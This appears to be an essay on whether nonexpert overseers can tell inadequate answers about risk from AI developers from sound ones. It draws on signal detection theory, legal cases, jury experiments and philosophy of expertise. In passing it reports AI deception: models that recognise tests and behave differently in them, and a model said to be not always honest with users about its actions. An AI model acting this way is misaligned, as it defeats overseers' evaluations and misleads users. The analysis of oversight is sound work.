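# Can nonexpert overseers detect inadequate answers from AI developers about risk?

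## What counts as an inadequate answer, and what it means to detect one

Companies that build large AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, tell outsiders about the dangers of their products by publishing policies and test results, replying to legislators' letters and sending staff to testify. Much of this information goes to nonexpert overseers, meaning people or bodies with the authority to question a developer but without the training to check its technical claims directly. These overseers write the laws on AI and decide lawsuits about it, so it matters whether they can tell a poor answer from a sound one.

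### Who asks, and what developers give them

Legislators question developers in committee rooms and by letter. City councils have begun to do the same. In October 2026 the New York City Council heard from staff at four developers and from former employees who described a reckless culture at the firms (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). The council's speaker wanted the testimony to help members draft legislation (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). Judges and jurors encounter developers' safety claims in lawsuits. Citizens' panels, whose organisers usually pick the members by lot, hear experts and then advise a government or parliament.

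These people receive risk disclosure, meaning anything a developer tells outsiders about the dangers of its systems.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a danger threshold. One threshold in Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. For such models, the company plans filters on what users can get out of the model, checks on users exempt from those filters, and security controls. Other commitments in the industry are looser. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined twelve companies' frameworks and found that most of the companies attach phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to big decisions such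 as pausing development, which makes it hard for an outsider to establish that a company broke its word.

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its capabilities, tests and safeguards. Cards can be very long. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, someone who routinely reads each new card admits to skipping parts of one that ran to 319 pages.

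A risk report has a wider scope. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under its current policy, assesses the company's activities as a whole, including models it runs only internally. It considers capabilities and protections together and gives an overall rating for each category of risk. The August 2026 edition is 186 pages long, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, another LessWrong post. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, welcomes these reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

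Letters and testimony differ from all of these because the overseer chooses the question. A letter gives the developer time to draft its reply. Rep. Casar's office (2026) published a letter in which members of Congress asked OpenAI about a security incident and complained that the company had not released the relevant logs. Testimony is spoken, sometimes under oath, and the questioner can follow up immediately.

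### Five ways to answer badly

An inadequate answer is one that evades the question, leaves out something material, rests on evidence that does not support it, or is false. Suppose a developer has tested its model on forty practice break-ins into copies of a hospital network. The model refused all forty with its safeguards on, but completed twelve with them off, as they might be if a thief stole the model. A council member who knows nothing about these tests asks whether the model can break into a hospital's computers.

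The witness might refuse to answer, saying, "We do not discuss security testing in public." There may be a good reason for refusing, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many safety details are legitimately confidential. The reply is still a non-answer because the council member doesn't get the information, but she can see that she lacks it.

She may miss a non-answer if the witness answers a different question, for example by saying "We take hospital security extremely seriously, and sixty people here work on nothing else." The classic legal example comes from a bankruptcy hearing in 1966. A lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had had one for about six months, in Zurich. That was true, but he had also kept a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years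 and passed more than $180,000 through it. A jury convicted him of perjury, and the Supreme Court threw out the conviction in *Bronston v. United States* (1973). Chief Justice Burger wrote for the Court that a literally true answer is not perjury even if the witness means it to mislead, and that "the burden is on the questioner to pin the witness down", which the lawyer could have done with one more question.

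Burger also explained in a footnote why such an answer can mislead. Competent witnesses usually give relevant answers, so a listener assumes that the remark about the company is relevant and infers a denial that the witness never made. The Court's remedy therefore depends on a questioner who notices that the question wasn't answered, which lawyers are trained to do but most council members are not. Civil procedure is stricter with witnesses than criminal law. When parties exchange information before a US civil trial, judges must treat an evasive or incomplete answer as a failure to answer, under a rule quoted in a guide from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida.

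Material omission is subtler still. The witness says, "When we tested the model on hospital networks, it refused every time." The answer is on the subject and true of the tests with the safeguards on, but it leaves out the twelve successes, which are material because they would change what the council member concludes. American securities law distinguishes between silence and misleading omission in a way that is useful here too. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue under a central antifraud rule over a company's silence alone; the silence has to make something the company did say misleading. SCOTUSblog, a site that covers the Court, reports that Justice Sotomayor compared a child who does not tell his parents he ate a whole cake with one who tells them he had dessert. The witness's answer is like the second child's.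 A system card that leaves out an embarrassing test altogether may be closer to the first child's silence, and readers have little chance of knowing, because public information, as Brundage and colleagues observe, rarely shows whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings.

An answer can also present all the evidence but draw the wrong conclusion from it. For example, a developer might say, "The model completed twelve break-ins with the safeguards off and none with them on, so no attacker will ever use it against a hospital." Forty refusals in testing do not show that, because an attacker may find a wording that the testers never tried, or may steal the model. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), warns more generally that testers who find no danger have not shown that the danger is low. Models are also increasingly likely to recognise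 a test and behave differently in it.

An answer can be inadequate even if its conclusion is right, so overseers have to judge whether the developer has given them good reason to believe it. For example, in its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. The company's tests of autonomous work had mostly stopped being informative because models were scoring near the top of them, so it relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR is an independent evaluator, an outside technical body that tests developers' models or reviews their safety claims. In its original review, METR (2026) objected to the size of the sample and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic's summary had counted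 one missing response as a "no". It judged the evidence inadequate to establish the conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that had come in since the model's release.

The last kind of inadequate answer is a false statement, such as "The model has never completed a break-in, in any test." This kind is the easiest to define, but it may be the hardest for the council member to detect, because nothing in the sentence shows that it is false and the records that would disprove it belong to the developer.

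### When "we do not know" is a good answer

Unlike these, an honest admission of ignorance can be an adequate answer. Suppose the witness gives both test results and adds, "We do not know whether a determined attacker could get past the safeguards. Our testers had two weeks and did not manage it." This answer is adequate because it tells the council member what the developer tried and what it still does not know. If the witness had said only "We do not know whether it can break into a hospital", despite the twelve successes on file, the answer would have been an evasion or a lie.

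Developers do admit uncertainty about risk. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic rated the danger that its models would help create new kinds of chemical or biological weapons as "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Six months later, the company was less confident about an unreleased model than it had been in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability. At about the same time, OpenAI was slowing the release of a model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Axios reported both in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In a later system card, Anthropic raised its rating of one catastrophic risk from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty. An overseer who treats every such admission as evasion will mark down some of the most candid answers.

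### Hits, false alarms and d′

That mistake is a false alarm, and any fair measure of detection has to count it. Psychologists and engineers use signal detection theory for this. Suppose a panel hears a set of answers and flags the ones it thinks inadequate. Its hit rate is the share of inadequate answers that it flags. Its false-alarm rate is the share of adequate answers that it flags. The theory supposes that each answer strikes the panel as more or less dubious, that inadequate answers seem more dubious on average, that the two groups overlap, and that the panel flags everything above some threshold. If both groups follow bell curves of equal spread, the distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is

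d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area below it. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. A panel that cannot tell good answers from bad has a d′ of 0, however many it flags. This quantity is sensitivity: the ability to tell inadequate answers from adequate ones, as opposed to doubting all of them equally. (In medicine the same word means the hit rate alone.)

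Take two panels that each hear 50 inadequate and 50 adequate answers.

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate answers flagged | 40 of 50 (80%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Adequate answers flagged | 35 of 50 (70%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Share of flags that are correct | 40 of 75 (53%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| d′ | 0.84 − 0.52 = 0.32 | 0.25 + 0.84 = 1.09 |

Panel A is worse than the other panel at distinguishing inadequate answers from adequate ones, even though it catches ten more of the inadequate ones. Its judgments are right 53% of the time, while flagging at random would be right 50% of the time with this mix of answers.

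At the current thresholds, Panel A is preferable if missing a bad answer does more than two and a half times as much harm as wrongly flagging a good one. But Panel B can lower its threshold. If it flags enough answers to catch 80% of the bad ones, as Panel A does, its d′ of 1.09 implies that it will wrongly flag about 40% of the good ones, or 20 answers compared with Panel A's 35. Panel A can't make a similar improvement, because changing its threshold won't raise its d′.

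Panel A has a lot of general scepticism, meaning lower belief in every answer, good or bad, which raises both detections and false alarms. A warning that companies lie, a hostile witness or a week of bad news may produce it. General scepticism can be useful, but an overseer who disbelieves everybody gives a developer little reason to be candid. It also makes research misleading, because a study that reports only how many flawed claims people caught cannot show whether they became better judges or just more suspicious.

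The share of correct flags also depends on how common inadequate answers are. If only 10 answers in 100 were inadequate, Panel B would flag 6 of those and 18 of the 90 adequate ones, so three quarters of its flags would be wrong even though its d′ would be the same. When most answers are adequate, overseers need high sensitivity for their flags to be reliable.

### Where the evidence comes from

We can't measure what share of inadequate answers overseers detect without knowing which answers were inadequate. At a real AI hearing, nobody in the room may know, and such hearings are also recent. Better evidence comes from institutions that have long put technical claims before nonexperts.

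Juries are the most closely studied of them. Jurors hear expert witnesses, who often dispute each other's claims, and decide which to believe. In mock trials, researchers can write the flaw into the testimony themselves, so they can count hits and false alarms. Technology assessment offices study technologies for a parliament and report to its members, so their record is evidence about what happens when nonexperts have specialists working for them. Deliberative panels are groups of ordinary citizens, usually chosen by lot, who hear experts, question them and reach conclusions together, so they provide evidence about whether discussion helps. None of these closely matches a council questioning an AI developer. In a trial, for example, lawyers have months to obtain the other side's documents.

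There are roughly three views on whether nonexperts can judge technical answers. Some people hold that they cannot do so at all, because it takes training they lack. Others think they can if they are given the right help through procedure, such as an opposing expert or indirect evidence. Indirect evidence means signs of an expert's reliability that a layperson can check, such as track record, interests and the agreement of independent experts. A third group argues that overseers need their own technical staff, who can read the 319 pages and who answer to the overseer rather than the developer.

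## The case that nonexperts cannot judge technical answers

In 1901 Learned Hand, a lawyer who later became one of the most respected judges in the United States, published an article on expert witnesses in the *Harvard Law Review*. American courts let each side bring its own expert and left the jury to choose between them. Hand asked how jurors could do this when the experts' statements were "each founded upon an experience confessedly foreign in kind to their own". He pointed out that if jurors were competent to judge such statements, the court would not need the experts.

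The people who evaluate expert testimony know less about the subject than the witnesses do, which Hans and Saks (2018), in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*, call the fundamental paradox of expert evidence. Judges have the same problem. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to check that an expert's methods were reliable before letting a jury hear the testimony. When the case went back to a lower court, the judge who had to do this wrote that he and his colleagues were "largely untrained in science and certainly no match for any of the witnesses". Gross (1991), in *Expert Evidence*, sees the same difficulty outside the courts, when patients choose between treatments or Congress considers new weapons. A council member questioning an AI developer may be worse off than a juror, because there may be no second expert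 present.

Saks (2023) calls nonexperts' reliance on a witness's credibility "more of an illusion than a solution", though a common view is that they can judge the witness even if they can't judge the science.

### Why choosing between experts may be arbitrary

The philosopher John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, asked what a layperson should believe about questions she cannot investigate. His argument runs roughly like this:

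1. On many technical questions, a layperson has not done the research, could not do it, cannot assess the research that experts have done, and may not even understand it.
2. She can still have good reason to think that an expert has good reasons for his view, because she knows he has studied the question carefully and at length.
3. His view is less likely to be mistaken than hers. If she raises an objection, only someone with his training can tell whether it is a good one.
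4. So she should normally defer to the experts rather than make up her own mind.
5. When experts disagree, her cruder inquiry cannot settle what their research has left unsettled.
6. Therefore, when experts disagree, she must either suspend belief or choose on a basis that isn't rational.

Hardwig was partly defending laypeople, and wanted to show that he could rationally believe in relativity despite his losing struggle with freshman calculus. But his argument implies that a questioner at a hearing can do little to judge an expert's answers. He thinks the right questions may expose only a few obvious quacks. A witness may concede a point under cross-examination, but it takes an expert to say whether the point matters. The questioner can ask other experts about the witness, as a patient might ask her doctor about a cardiologist, but the questioner is then relying on those experts instead.

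He does make an exception: a layperson can rationally refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. AI developers have an obvious stake in what overseers conclude about their products, so this exception may cover most of what they say. But it only removes a reason to believe an answer, and the overseer still doesn't know whether the answer is true. If she discounts everything developers tell her, she is sceptical in general but no better at telling adequate answers from inadequate ones.

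Scott Brewer, a legal philosopher, applied similar reasoning to trials in a 1998 article, *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process*. Dillon (2018), in *Expertise on Trial*, sets out the argument in detail. In brief:

1. A verdict that depends on a scientific finding is legitimate only if the judge or jury reached that finding in a way that was not arbitrary.
2. Nonexperts cannot reach it by weighing the experts' reasons, because they do not understand them.
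3. That leaves general logic, the witness's demeanour and the witness's credentials.
4. General logic exposes few errors, because few expert mistakes are obvious enough for a layperson to spot. Demeanour has no particular connection with being right. Credentials are often about equal on the two sides, and a layperson also needs some way of knowing which credentials count.
5. Therefore, a nonexpert choosing between sincere experts with roughly equal credentials will on average do no better than a coin toss, and the verdict is illegitimate even if it happens to be correct.

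Dillon uses the example of a traffic accident to explain the demand for legitimacy. Nobody would accept a verdict if the court had tossed a coin to decide whether the light was red, even though the coin would be right about half the time.

Giving nonexperts a list of things to check may not help if they don't understand the items on it. After *Daubert*, judges had a list that included whether anyone could in principle prove the expert's theory false (falsifiability) and how often the method gave wrong results (its error rate). Dillon cites a survey of 400 state judges in which 88% called falsifiability a useful guide but only 6% clearly understood it. For error rates, 91% called them useful and 4% clearly understood them.

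Both arguments depend on the claim that choosing between experts without understanding their reasons is arbitrary. In signal detection terms, Brewer concludes that nonexperts have a d′ of 0 when the experts' credentials are about equal. This doesn't follow from their failure to understand the reasons alone. Someone who can't read a weather chart can still count whose forecasts come true, and trusting the forecaster with the better record would not be arbitrary. The philosopher Alvin Goldman made a similar reply in 2001, arguing that laypeople can use indirect evidence. To rule that out, Brewer would have to show that nothing a layperson can see is evidence of who is right. His conclusion covers a narrower case, in which the experts are sincere and have about equal credentials.

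### What people do when they cannot follow the evidence

An overseer who can't assess an answer on its merits will usually form an opinion of it anyway. Psychologists who study persuasion distinguish between weighing the content of a message and relying on shortcuts, such as whether the speaker seems to be an expert. People rely on shortcuts when they don't care enough to think hard. In a 1981 experiment, participants heard an argument for compulsory exams in the final year of college. The argument's supposed source, either a national education commission or a high-school class, swayed participants whom the exams would not affect, while the argument's quality swayed those with a personal stake.

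Even conscientious jurors and legislators take shortcuts when the material is too difficult. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, tested this with 54 adults from around Princeton, New Jersey, all eligible for jury service. Each watched an hour-long video of a made-up trial in which a worker claimed that industrial chemicals called PCBs had given him cancer. The only issue was whether the PCBs had caused it, and each side called one expert.

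The researchers varied the language and credentials of the worker's expert. In some versions he used plain words, saying for example that PCBs caused liver disease in rats, mice and monkeys. In others he used technical terms, such as "hepatomegaly" and "lymphoid atrophy". Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the plain and technical versions conveyed the same information. His credentials were either strong, with degrees from prestigious universities and 45 published articles on cancer, or moderate, with degrees from obscure colleges and far fewer articles. The company's expert always had strong credentials and spoke technically. The mock jurors then gave individual verdicts and estimated the probability that PCBs had caused the illness.

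| Worker's expert | Jurors who found for the worker | Average estimate that PCBs caused the cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Technical language, strong credentials | 91% | 96% |
| Technical language, moderate credentials | 64% | 49% |
| Plain language, strong credentials | 64% | 53% |
| Plain language, moderate credentials | 83% | 70% |

When the expert spoke technically, strong credentials nearly doubled the jurors' estimate that his side was right, but they did not help him when he spoke plainly. In that case he did somewhat better with moderate credentials, though the difference could easily be chance.

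The verdicts are weaker evidence than the article suggests. It gives a p-value of .001 for the difference between 91% and 64%, but those percentages correspond to only about 11 votes in a group of 12 and 10 in a group of 16. A two-sided Fisher's exact test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.18, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large nearly one time in five. The probability estimates show the effect of credentials much more clearly.

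Jurors also found the expert with strong credentials far more convincing when he was hard to follow. They put the probability at 96% after his technical testimony and 53% after the plain version. Cooper and colleagues did not predict this result and could not readily explain it. If it holds outside the laboratory, a well-known AI company might gain by giving a council an answer the council can't understand.

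The expert's evidence was equally good in every version, so the experiment doesn't show that jurors believe bad answers. Experiments in which researchers plant a flaw in the evidence test this more directly. Trusting the better-qualified witness is also reasonable if you can't follow what he says. Cross-examination or discussion among the mock jurors might have drawn their attention back to the content, but the experiment included neither. The jurors did remember what they heard, getting about 7 out of 10 true-or-false questions right on average, so an overseer who can repeat a developer's claims accurately has not necessarily evaluated them.

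A good general education may not prevent this. Hans (2025), in *Juries Judging Science*, notes that judges use many of the same mental shortcuts as everyone else.

### Why AI may be a harder case

Brewer wrote about trials, where the science has often had years to develop, but AI changes much faster. Hardwig thinks an expert deserves deference because his inquiry has been "sustained, prolonged, and systematic", yet a council may be asking about a model only a few months old. Overseers' knowledge of the field also goes out of date quickly. A legislator who had learned what a good score meant on Anthropic's tests of autonomous work would have had to learn something else once models were scoring near the top.

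Specialists also disagree about the dangers. The New York City Council heard from developers' staff and from former employees who took a much darker view of the same companies. Hardwig thinks a layperson has no rational way to choose between specialists who disagree like this. To go by the majority, the council would have to decide who counts as a specialist. Dillon describes how courts faced this problem under an older rule from *Frye v. United States* (1923), which admitted scientific evidence only if the relevant scientific community generally accepted the method behind it. Judges had to decide whose opinions to count, and a narrow definition of the community tended to favour the side offering the evidence. If a developer says that its model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, the relevant community might be AI researchers, biologists or weapons specialists, and they may not agree.

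The developer also holds most of the data. Hardwig argues that a chain of trust is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence, and in AI that person usually works for the company. He worries less about bias among experts because they can test each other's arguments and catch those acting in bad faith. Outside specialists can't do that with records they have never seen, such as the logs that members of Congress complained OpenAI had not released. Several independent experts who agree with a developer may all be relying on the same company summary.

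### Leaving the judgment to technical bodies

People who accept these arguments usually want someone with technical training to judge. Hand favoured neutral experts, and as a judge in 1911 he wondered how long courts would "blunder along without the aid of unpartisan and authoritative scientific assistance". Brewer wanted the person deciding the case to have both legal authority and scientific competence. Dillon objects that nobody can be an expert in every science that comes before a court. He proposes instead that the federal courts have an office of scientists who would decide scientific questions before trial and testify at trial.

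For AI, a government agency or an independent evaluator would examine a developer's tests and rule on whether they support its claims. The council or legislature would then accept that ruling and decide what to do. This differs from hiring technical staff to advise legislators, who would still judge the tests themselves.

Gross found that attempts to use neutral, court-appointed experts had failed repeatedly in formal litigation but worked reasonably well in some administrative settings. An agency that licenses or inspects AI models would probably resemble those administrative settings more closely.

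However, nonexperts still have to choose and supervise the people who run such a body. If legislators can't tell good experts from bad ones, they can't reliably staff it with good ones. They could ask other experts for recommendations, but they would have to choose those experts too. And if they can choose well by looking at qualifications and reputations, then choosing between experts without understanding their reasons isn't always arbitrary, and the main premise is false as a general claim.

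Defenders can reply that appointing an expert is easier than deciding which of two experts is right. In a lawsuit, each side can look for a witness whose credentials match the other's, whereas a legislature filling a post can consider the whole field and take its time. Dillon cites a suggestion that credentials may be good enough to decide whom to appoint, even if they can't settle a scientific dispute. Hardwig adds that a layperson who picks a lesser expert by mistake will still get a better opinion than her own. This defence of technical bodies is reasonable, but those who make it concede that laypeople can learn something from outward signs of expertise.

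It also barely addresses how legislators would supervise the body. They would have to notice if it became too close to the companies it examines, or started approving models on weak evidence. They would learn about its work mainly from its own reports, which they are no better trained to check than the developers' reports.

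## The case that nonexperts can judge when they have indirect evidence

Legislators who had to pick the members of a technical body would rely on outward signs of expertise. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argues that such signs can also help a layperson decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He accepts Hardwig's point that the layperson lacks the experts' own reasons for their conclusions, but thinks she may have other reasons to believe that one of them is more likely to be right. In one of his examples, you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. If you open your eyes and see that the speaker is blindfolded, you should stop believing him, even if you haven't checked any of his descriptions.

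Jurors can use indirect evidence to assess eyewitnesses. They did not see the crime, but they can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. Goldman lists five sources of such evidence about experts: the arguments they exchange, their interests and biases, their track records, the agreement of other experts, and appraisals of them by people who know the field.

*Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (Anderson, 2011) offers a similar checklist for anyone with a high-school education and access to the web. They should ask whether a speaker has expertise in the subject, is honest, and answers criticism from others who know the subject. Anderson argues that if the vast majority of experts who meet these criteria agree, a layperson should accept their view. She tried this on climate change, starting from Wikipedia, and soon found two surveys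 in which about 97% of the most active climate researchers accepted that human activity was warming the planet.

### What outward signs can show

A layperson can't check most of what experts say to each other, but she can notice whether each has a reply to the other's points. If one expert always has a reply and the other never does, Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first knows more. The evidence is weak, because a well-coached witness can produce something that sounds like a reply to anything. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too.

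Anderson's narrower test is whether someone keeps repeating a claim after others have publicly refuted it, without responding to the refutation. She imagines a man who denies evolution and says that no fossils show one species turning into another. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils that runs from a four-legged land animal to modern whales. The man says again that there are no such fossils. Someone who knows nothing about whales can see that he hasn't answered. If he had said that two of the animals in the series were reptiles, he would have passed the test, because that would be a relevant reply if it were true. The test can therefore expose an evasion but not a false statement.

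Appraisals by other experts include degrees, prizes, professional licences and ratings. Anderson ranks speakers on an eight-step scale, from laypeople through scientists in other fields to the leaders of the field in question, and thinks that anyone can place a scientist on it with a web search. But it can be hard to know which field is the right one. *The Physicist and The Sheep Farmer* (Waldman, 2026) describes a case from Cumbria, in northern England, where rain brought down radioactive caesium after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. The British government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep there and said that the ban would last three weeks. It relied on nuclear physicists, who knew of tests in which soil soon locked caesium in. Those tests used alkaline clay, but the Cumbrian hills are acidic peat, in which caesium keeps circulating. The government did not lift the last restrictions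 until 2012. The physicists were experts on caesium, but they knew little about the soil or the sheep and ignored the farmers, who knew about both.

After the three weeks, the farmers could see for themselves that the forecast was wrong. Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence because anybody may later be able to answer a question that only experts can answer today. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day can look up and see whether there is one. Experts with proven records can also vouch for people they have trained or worked with, which gives a layperson evidence about experts whose own records nobody has checked. So a layperson can sometimes do better than a coin toss. However, Goldman admits that laypeople will only occasionally know the records of the experts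 they have to judge, and that jurors can't look them up.

Experts' interests are easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may choose to sponsor studies of drugs they expect to do well. Knowing about interests also doesn't help a layperson choose between two experts if both have them, or if the whole field has the same bias. Goldman suggests that researchers competing for funds may habitually exaggerate the strength of their findings to outsiders, who will have trouble noticing.

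### How much agreement is worth

A layperson might simply count the experts on each side. Goldman uses probability theory to show when this goes wrong. When an expert endorses a claim, the odds that the claim is true change as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance of endorsing it if it is true ÷ chance of endorsing it if it is false)

Suppose the odds that a claim is true start at 1 to 1, and an expert is three times as likely to endorse it if it is true as if it is false. Her endorsement raises the odds to 3 to 1. If a second, equally reliable expert independently endorses the claim, the odds rise to 9 to 1. A third such endorsement raises them to 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%.

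If the experts are not independent, a nonexpert has to estimate how likely the second was to endorse the claim given that the first already had. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. They are as sure to repeat his false claims as his true ones, so each follower's agreement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 1, and even a thousand followers leave the odds unchanged. The same holds if a follower agrees with the guru only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as he agrees equally often whether the guru is right or wrong. An expert who would repeat an AI developer's claim whether or not it was true also multiplies the odds by 1.

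Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle isn't true in general. It may fail when people choose carefully whom to follow. If a hundred people each picked the same guru after checking his past predictions, their choices are evidence that he is reliable, even if they now repeat everything he says.

Outside reviewers of AI systems are rarely mere followers, but they may all rely on test results from the developer. Suppose a developer says that its safeguards stop a model from breaking into hospital networks. If the claim is false, suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer's results hide the problem, perhaps because it left out some tests. Each reviewer reads the results carefully and endorses the claim 90% of the time if the results look good and 30% of the time if they reveal a problem. The table gives the odds that the claim is true when every reviewer endorses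 it, starting from even odds.

| Reviewers | Each ran adequate tests of their own | All relied on the developer's results | All would repeat the claim regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | just under 2 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

Reviewers who rely on the developer's results can't raise the odds above 2 to 1, however many there are, because the same omission would fool all of them. One reviewer who ran her own tests provides stronger evidence than all of them together. If the chance that the results would hide a problem were only 10%, the limit would be 10 to 1.

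Criticism from reviewers like these is stronger evidence than praise, because the developer's results may make a false claim look good but are unlikely to make a true one look bad. In the same example, one reviewer's endorsement raises even odds only to 1.5 to 1, while one refusal to endorse the claim lowers them to 1 to 4.

A legislator can therefore learn a lot by asking each reviewer what evidence he looked at that did not come from the developer. Goldman also counts an expert as partly independent if she hears another expert's reasons, thinks of objections he did not consider, and answers them. METR did something like this when it objected to Anthropic's survey of 16 staff but accepted the company's conclusion because of other evidence. The objection showed that METR was willing to disagree, which makes its agreement stronger evidence.

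### What a legislator could check about an AI company

Legislators can already check some of this evidence for AI companies. The easiest part of a company's track record to check is whether it has kept its promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments they made in 2023. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83.3%. Eleven of the companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that someone would need to copy a model. The scores depend on what companies disclose, so a company that scored zero may have protected its weights without saying so.

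Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their systems became too dangerous, according to expert reviewers cited in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a newsletter article, recalls that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, a forecast that is now part of the critics' own track record.

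A dropped promise is a good reason to doubt a company's next promise, but a weaker reason to doubt its test results. To judge the test results, a legislator would want to know how often the company's past technical claims turned out to be true. Nobody has such a record for the worst dangers, because those events have not happened, and years without a catastrophe are weak evidence. Suppose a company estimates the risk of a catastrophe at 1% a year and a critic estimates it at 5%. Ten years without one have a probability of about 90% if the company is right and 60% if the critic is right, so they favour the company's estimate by only 1.5 to 1.

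Forecasts about smaller matters accumulate faster. A legislature could ask each developer to predict which tests its next model will pass and how long its safeguards will hold against outside attackers, and publish the results a year later. This record would help identify people who understand these systems, but skill at predicting test scores might not carry over to predicting rare disasters, just as the physicists' knowledge of caesium did not carry over to peat.

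The developers' financial interest is easy to see. Hermle and Leicht argue that even a company that starts out caring about safety comes under pressure to maximise profits, because investors in billion-dollar training runs will not tolerate commitments that reduce their returns. But a legislator who distrusts everything a company says for this reason is only being sceptical in general, and can't tell which of its answers are inadequate.

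A developer may also gain by calling its model dangerous, because a dangerous model sounds like a powerful one. Its critics may have interests too, since former employees may hold grudges and campaign groups need donations. It helps to ask whether a statement goes against the interests of the person making it. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned launch. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the company's head of safety systems said the model was not always honest with users about what it had done. A company has little reason to invent a fault in a product it was about to sell, so that statement is more credible than a general remark about how powerful AI is becoming.

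Nonexperts may learn the most by checking whether a developer has answered its critics, because this can differ from one answer to the next. A legislator's office could list the objections in an outside review, such as METR's complaints about the staff survey, and look for a reply to each in the company's next report. This takes patience but little technical knowledge. It would identify objections the company ignored, but not relevant replies that are wrong.

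Anderson also marks down anyone who refuses to share data without a good reason. AI developers often don't publish their safety results. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that of 30 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for their users), 25 had no published internal safety results and 23 had no published data from outside testing. But a legislator often won't be able to tell whether a developer has a good reason for its secrecy.

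Legislators can easily find appraisals of AI developers. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades the main developers, and Axios reports that Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, so a legislator should also take its interests into account. Scores were also low in a review of safety frameworks by Stelling and colleagues. They calculated that a company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would still score only 51%, almost three times the median. These marks compare companies or their policies, so a legislator can't use them to determine which of a company's answers at a hearing were sound.

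Agreement among experts is harder to use, because they disagree about many of the dangers of AI. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment until there is a consensus. A legislator can suspend judgment and still vote, since not knowing whether a model is safe may be a good reason to require more tests.

### Fields with no outside check

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that indirect evidence may fail completely in some fields. In many fields, anyone can recognise success. Most people can't assess an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but they can see that planes rarely crash. Other fields lack such a test but can be checked through a field that relies on them. Few people can judge particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and their reactors work. Nguyen calls a field with neither kind of check a cognitive island, because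 only someone who already has expertise in it can identify the experts. His main candidates are morality and art.

On a cognitive island, a subject with no test of expertise that all sides accept, complete novices cannot tell who the experts are. People who know a little may be worse off than they realise, because they use their own judgment to choose experts. If that judgment is poor, they choose bad experts who then confirm their mistakes. People with different views will also choose different experts and have no way to settle the disagreement. If the dangers of AI were a subject like this, a divided committee could not agree on whom to ask.

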